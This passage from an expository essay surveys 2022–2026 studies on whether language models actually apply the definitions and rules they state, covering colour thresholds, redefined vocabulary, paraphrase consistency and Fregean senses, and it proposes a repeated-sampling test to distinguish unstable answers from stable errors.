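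In these tests the examples are in the prompt, but they can also be spread across a model's training documents. Suppose one document records that a function turns 4 into 7, and another that it turns 10 into 13. If the model later states that the function adds 3, it is stating a rule that neither document contained. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, reports that models could state such hidden information without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and training on the examples sometimes worked even when putting them in the prompt did not. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) relates this to a finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe the behaviour that researchers are training them to display.

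Models can therefore do more than repeat definitions they have read. But the description and the outputs could both come from the same information in the weights, without the model using the description to produce the outputs.

### What models of 2026 can do

The gap between stating a definition and applying it has narrowed most for definitions given in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that give a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0 per cent. Without the redefinition, both GPT models used the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time, so the definition changed their answers. The much smaller Mistral-7B had rarely followed swapped codebook definitions, although that task was harder and stranger.

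A definition that a model writes itself can be much less useful than a correct one it is given. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 multiple-choice questions about the vocabulary of an invented trading desk and an invented restaurant group. It answered 69.9 per cent correctly without a definition, 96.6 per cent with the right one, and 70.8 per cent when it first explained each term from its own knowledge. Its explanations corrected 86 answers and made 79 others wrong, so the model was not simply ignoring them. They often could not help because the vocabulary gave common words special meanings that the model had no way of knowing.

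Some 2026 models also recognise the members of a class better than they can list them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their reasoning switched off. On one kind of problem, both scored between 0.93 and 0.96 when judging individual candidates. When listing the whole class, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. Both also had a large gap on problems about code. Few people would say that someone who would recognise every European capital but leaves several out of a list has two concepts of a capital. Yet if a concept is a class, each model seems to have two concepts, the class it lists and the class it accepts.

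Models can also accept a definition that is missing an essential part. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on an incomplete definition of "standby redundancy", in which a spare component takes over when the main one fails. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning, accepted the definition. GPT-5.2 restored the missing phrase in its reasoning and then judged the definition correct. Models without reasoning detected the omission. GPT-5.2 seems to have had the correct meaning of the term but interpreted the definition too charitably, so its answer is poor evidence of what concept it has.

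Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tested whether models follow their own stated rules for naming colours. Each model stated what percentage of an object's pixels must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour, then named the colour of partly coloured line drawings. A model that states a threshold of 50 per cent should call an apple "white" if 40 per cent of it is red. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases for objects with a usual colour, such as apples.

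The models followed their stated rules more often for abstract shapes than for objects in their usual colours. After Nemitz and colleagues adjusted for how densely the drawings were inked, the gap was 24.6 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5-mini could estimate the coloured percentage accurately, so poor vision doesn't explain its failures. The models also stated higher thresholds when the picture contained more colour, though this effect was small for GPT-5. If a model's stated rule changes with the picture, it is hard to treat that rule as the condition the model was already using.

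The 173 people in the study often broke their stated rules too. Those who stated a rule before seeing any drawings gave an average threshold of 60 per cent, but their answers fitted a threshold of about 33 per cent. For drawings near the boundary, people's answers matched their stated rules only about 30 per cent of the time. Nemitz and colleagues still describe people as faithful to their rules, because people tend to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. Earlier research put the overestimate at 10 to 20 per cent, which seems too small to explain the whole difference between 33 and 60. People's answers matched the lower threshold more than 80 per cent of the time, but that is partly because researchers derived it from those answers. The clearer contrast with models is that only people used about the same threshold for apples and for shapes.

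The measured gap can depend heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what characters know or believe (does Ann know that her milk is sour?) with questions that require using this information (will she pour it into her tea?). On one set of stories, a Llama model answered 99.4 per cent of the first kind correctly but 27.5 per cent of the second. On another set, no model's gap was larger than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the second kind.

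Model size matters as well. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the judgements about language implicit in a model's probabilities with the answers the model gives when asked. For Gemma 3 models not yet trained as assistants, the gap between the two in the best-resourced languages fell from 0.473 with one billion parameters to 0.070 with 27 billion. The paper attributes part of the gap to the question format, so the smaller models may have had trouble answering questions in that format.

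In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that no finite set of correct answers shows that a model has acquired a rule. In their addition tests, models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Barman and colleagues therefore recommend testing separately whether a model can form a rule and whether it can apply it. The model first turns a word problem into a general formula, then applies the formula to new numbers. This makes failures easier to locate, though a sceptic could still find a quus-like rule that fits every answer.

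### Asking in other words

The stated rule is not the only thing against which to check a model's answers. Another approach is to ask the same question in different words. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, did this with a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model answered a question, then paraphrased or translated the question itself, and answered the new version separately. The consistency score is

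C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*),

where rᵢ and rᵢ* are the answers to the two versions of question i. In the simplest case, f is 1 if the answers mean the same and 0 if they do not. The answers can be consistent without being correct. If the model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German, it is consistent but wrong, because the capital is Rabat.

GPT-3.5 often gave inconsistent answers across paraphrases and across the five languages tested, even to simple factual questions. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that its understanding of a task depended on the wording. Having the model write the new versions was a useful precaution, because a model treats two questions as equivalent at least while it is translating one into the other.

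Ohmer and colleagues took the idea of testing different "senses" from Frege, but admit that they use the word loosely. For Frege, a sentence and its translation can have the same sense. Someone who accepts "snow is white" but hesitates over its German translation may simply know little German. So an inconsistency between languages does not by itself show that a model has two senses.

Frege's theory also requires some answers to differ. "Ann believes that the morning star is a planet" can be true while "Ann believes that the evening star is a planet" is false, even though both phrases pick out Venus. Philosophers call contexts like this referentially opaque. A model that always treated the two phrases as interchangeable would be consistent about Venus but get some reports of Ann's beliefs wrong.

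*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) looked for this distinction in the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. It probed the models' internal activity and measured how similar their representations of sentences were. Both methods suggested that the models did not represent opacity well.

Wu and colleagues also studied the problem with artificial languages, whose sentences combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not". In the first language every expression has the same value wherever it appears, and in the second the surrounding formula can reverse an expression's value. They trained a network like GPT-2 on each language, using pairs of formulas with equal values. They then used a simple probe on the network's activity to predict whether two new formulas had the same value. Its accuracy was 98.8 per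 cent for the first language and 79.9 per cent for the second, where chance was 50 per cent. When the network had to evaluate single formulas itself, its average accuracy fell only from 97.0 per cent on the first language to 91.1 per cent on the second. The accuracy of a second kind of network, trained to fill in missing words, fell from 95.4 per cent to chance.

The artificial languages give good evidence that meaning is harder for such networks to learn when it depends on context. They give less evidence about what larger models can do with more varied training. GPT-2, BERT and GPT-3.5 are all far weaker than the models of 2026, so their failures should not count as evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

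### Several senses, an unstable intension or an error

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about the morning star and "no" to the same question about the evening star. It may have two senses that it has not connected, its intension may be unstable, or it may have made a mistake. Asking each version many times can help distinguish these explanations.

Let p be the probability of "yes" with the first wording and q the probability with the second. Two independent answers to the first wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two to the second agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An answer to the first wording and an independent answer to the second agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the two same-wording probabilities minus the mixed-wording probability is (p − q)².

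Suppose a model answers yes to one wording of a question with probability p and to another wording with probability q. If p and q are both 0.8, any two answers agree 68 per cent of the time, whether or not the wording changes, so the disagreement comes from unstable answers rather than the wording. If p is 1 and q is 0, answers to the same wording always agree and answers to different wordings never do. The model could then be using two senses of the term or making a stable error.

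The test needs a temperature high enough for answers to vary. Ohmer and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable output more often and can hide instability. Wu and Xiao used a higher temperature when they repeated their questions about the invented vocabulary. DeepSeek V4 Flash had first answered 229 of the 761 questions wrongly, and for 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer in all ten repeats. Those 93 errors were consistent rather than random, but they were not evidence of several senses, because the model lacked the special definitions.

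Related questions can help to distinguish two senses from a stable error. A person with two unconnected senses for Venus can reason sensibly with each, and will make the answers consistent on learning that both phrases pick out the same planet. A slip in reasoning should disappear when the model checks its work, even if nobody mentions the second phrase. If the model is weak in German, it should also make mistakes on German questions unrelated to Venus. Belief reports are another check, because a model with two senses should not swap the phrases in a report of what Ann believes if she doesn't know that they pick out the same planet.

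To test whether a stated definition guides a model's sorting, researchers could change the definition, as they do with written policies. In the colour experiment, they could tell a model that had stated a threshold of 50 per cent to use 30 per cent instead. If the definition guides the sorting, the model's answers should change only for drawings that are at least 30 but less than 50 per cent coloured. If the model states the new threshold correctly but its answers stay the same, the statement does not control the sorting. If only those answers change, the model can follow the stated rule, but it may have been using a different one before.
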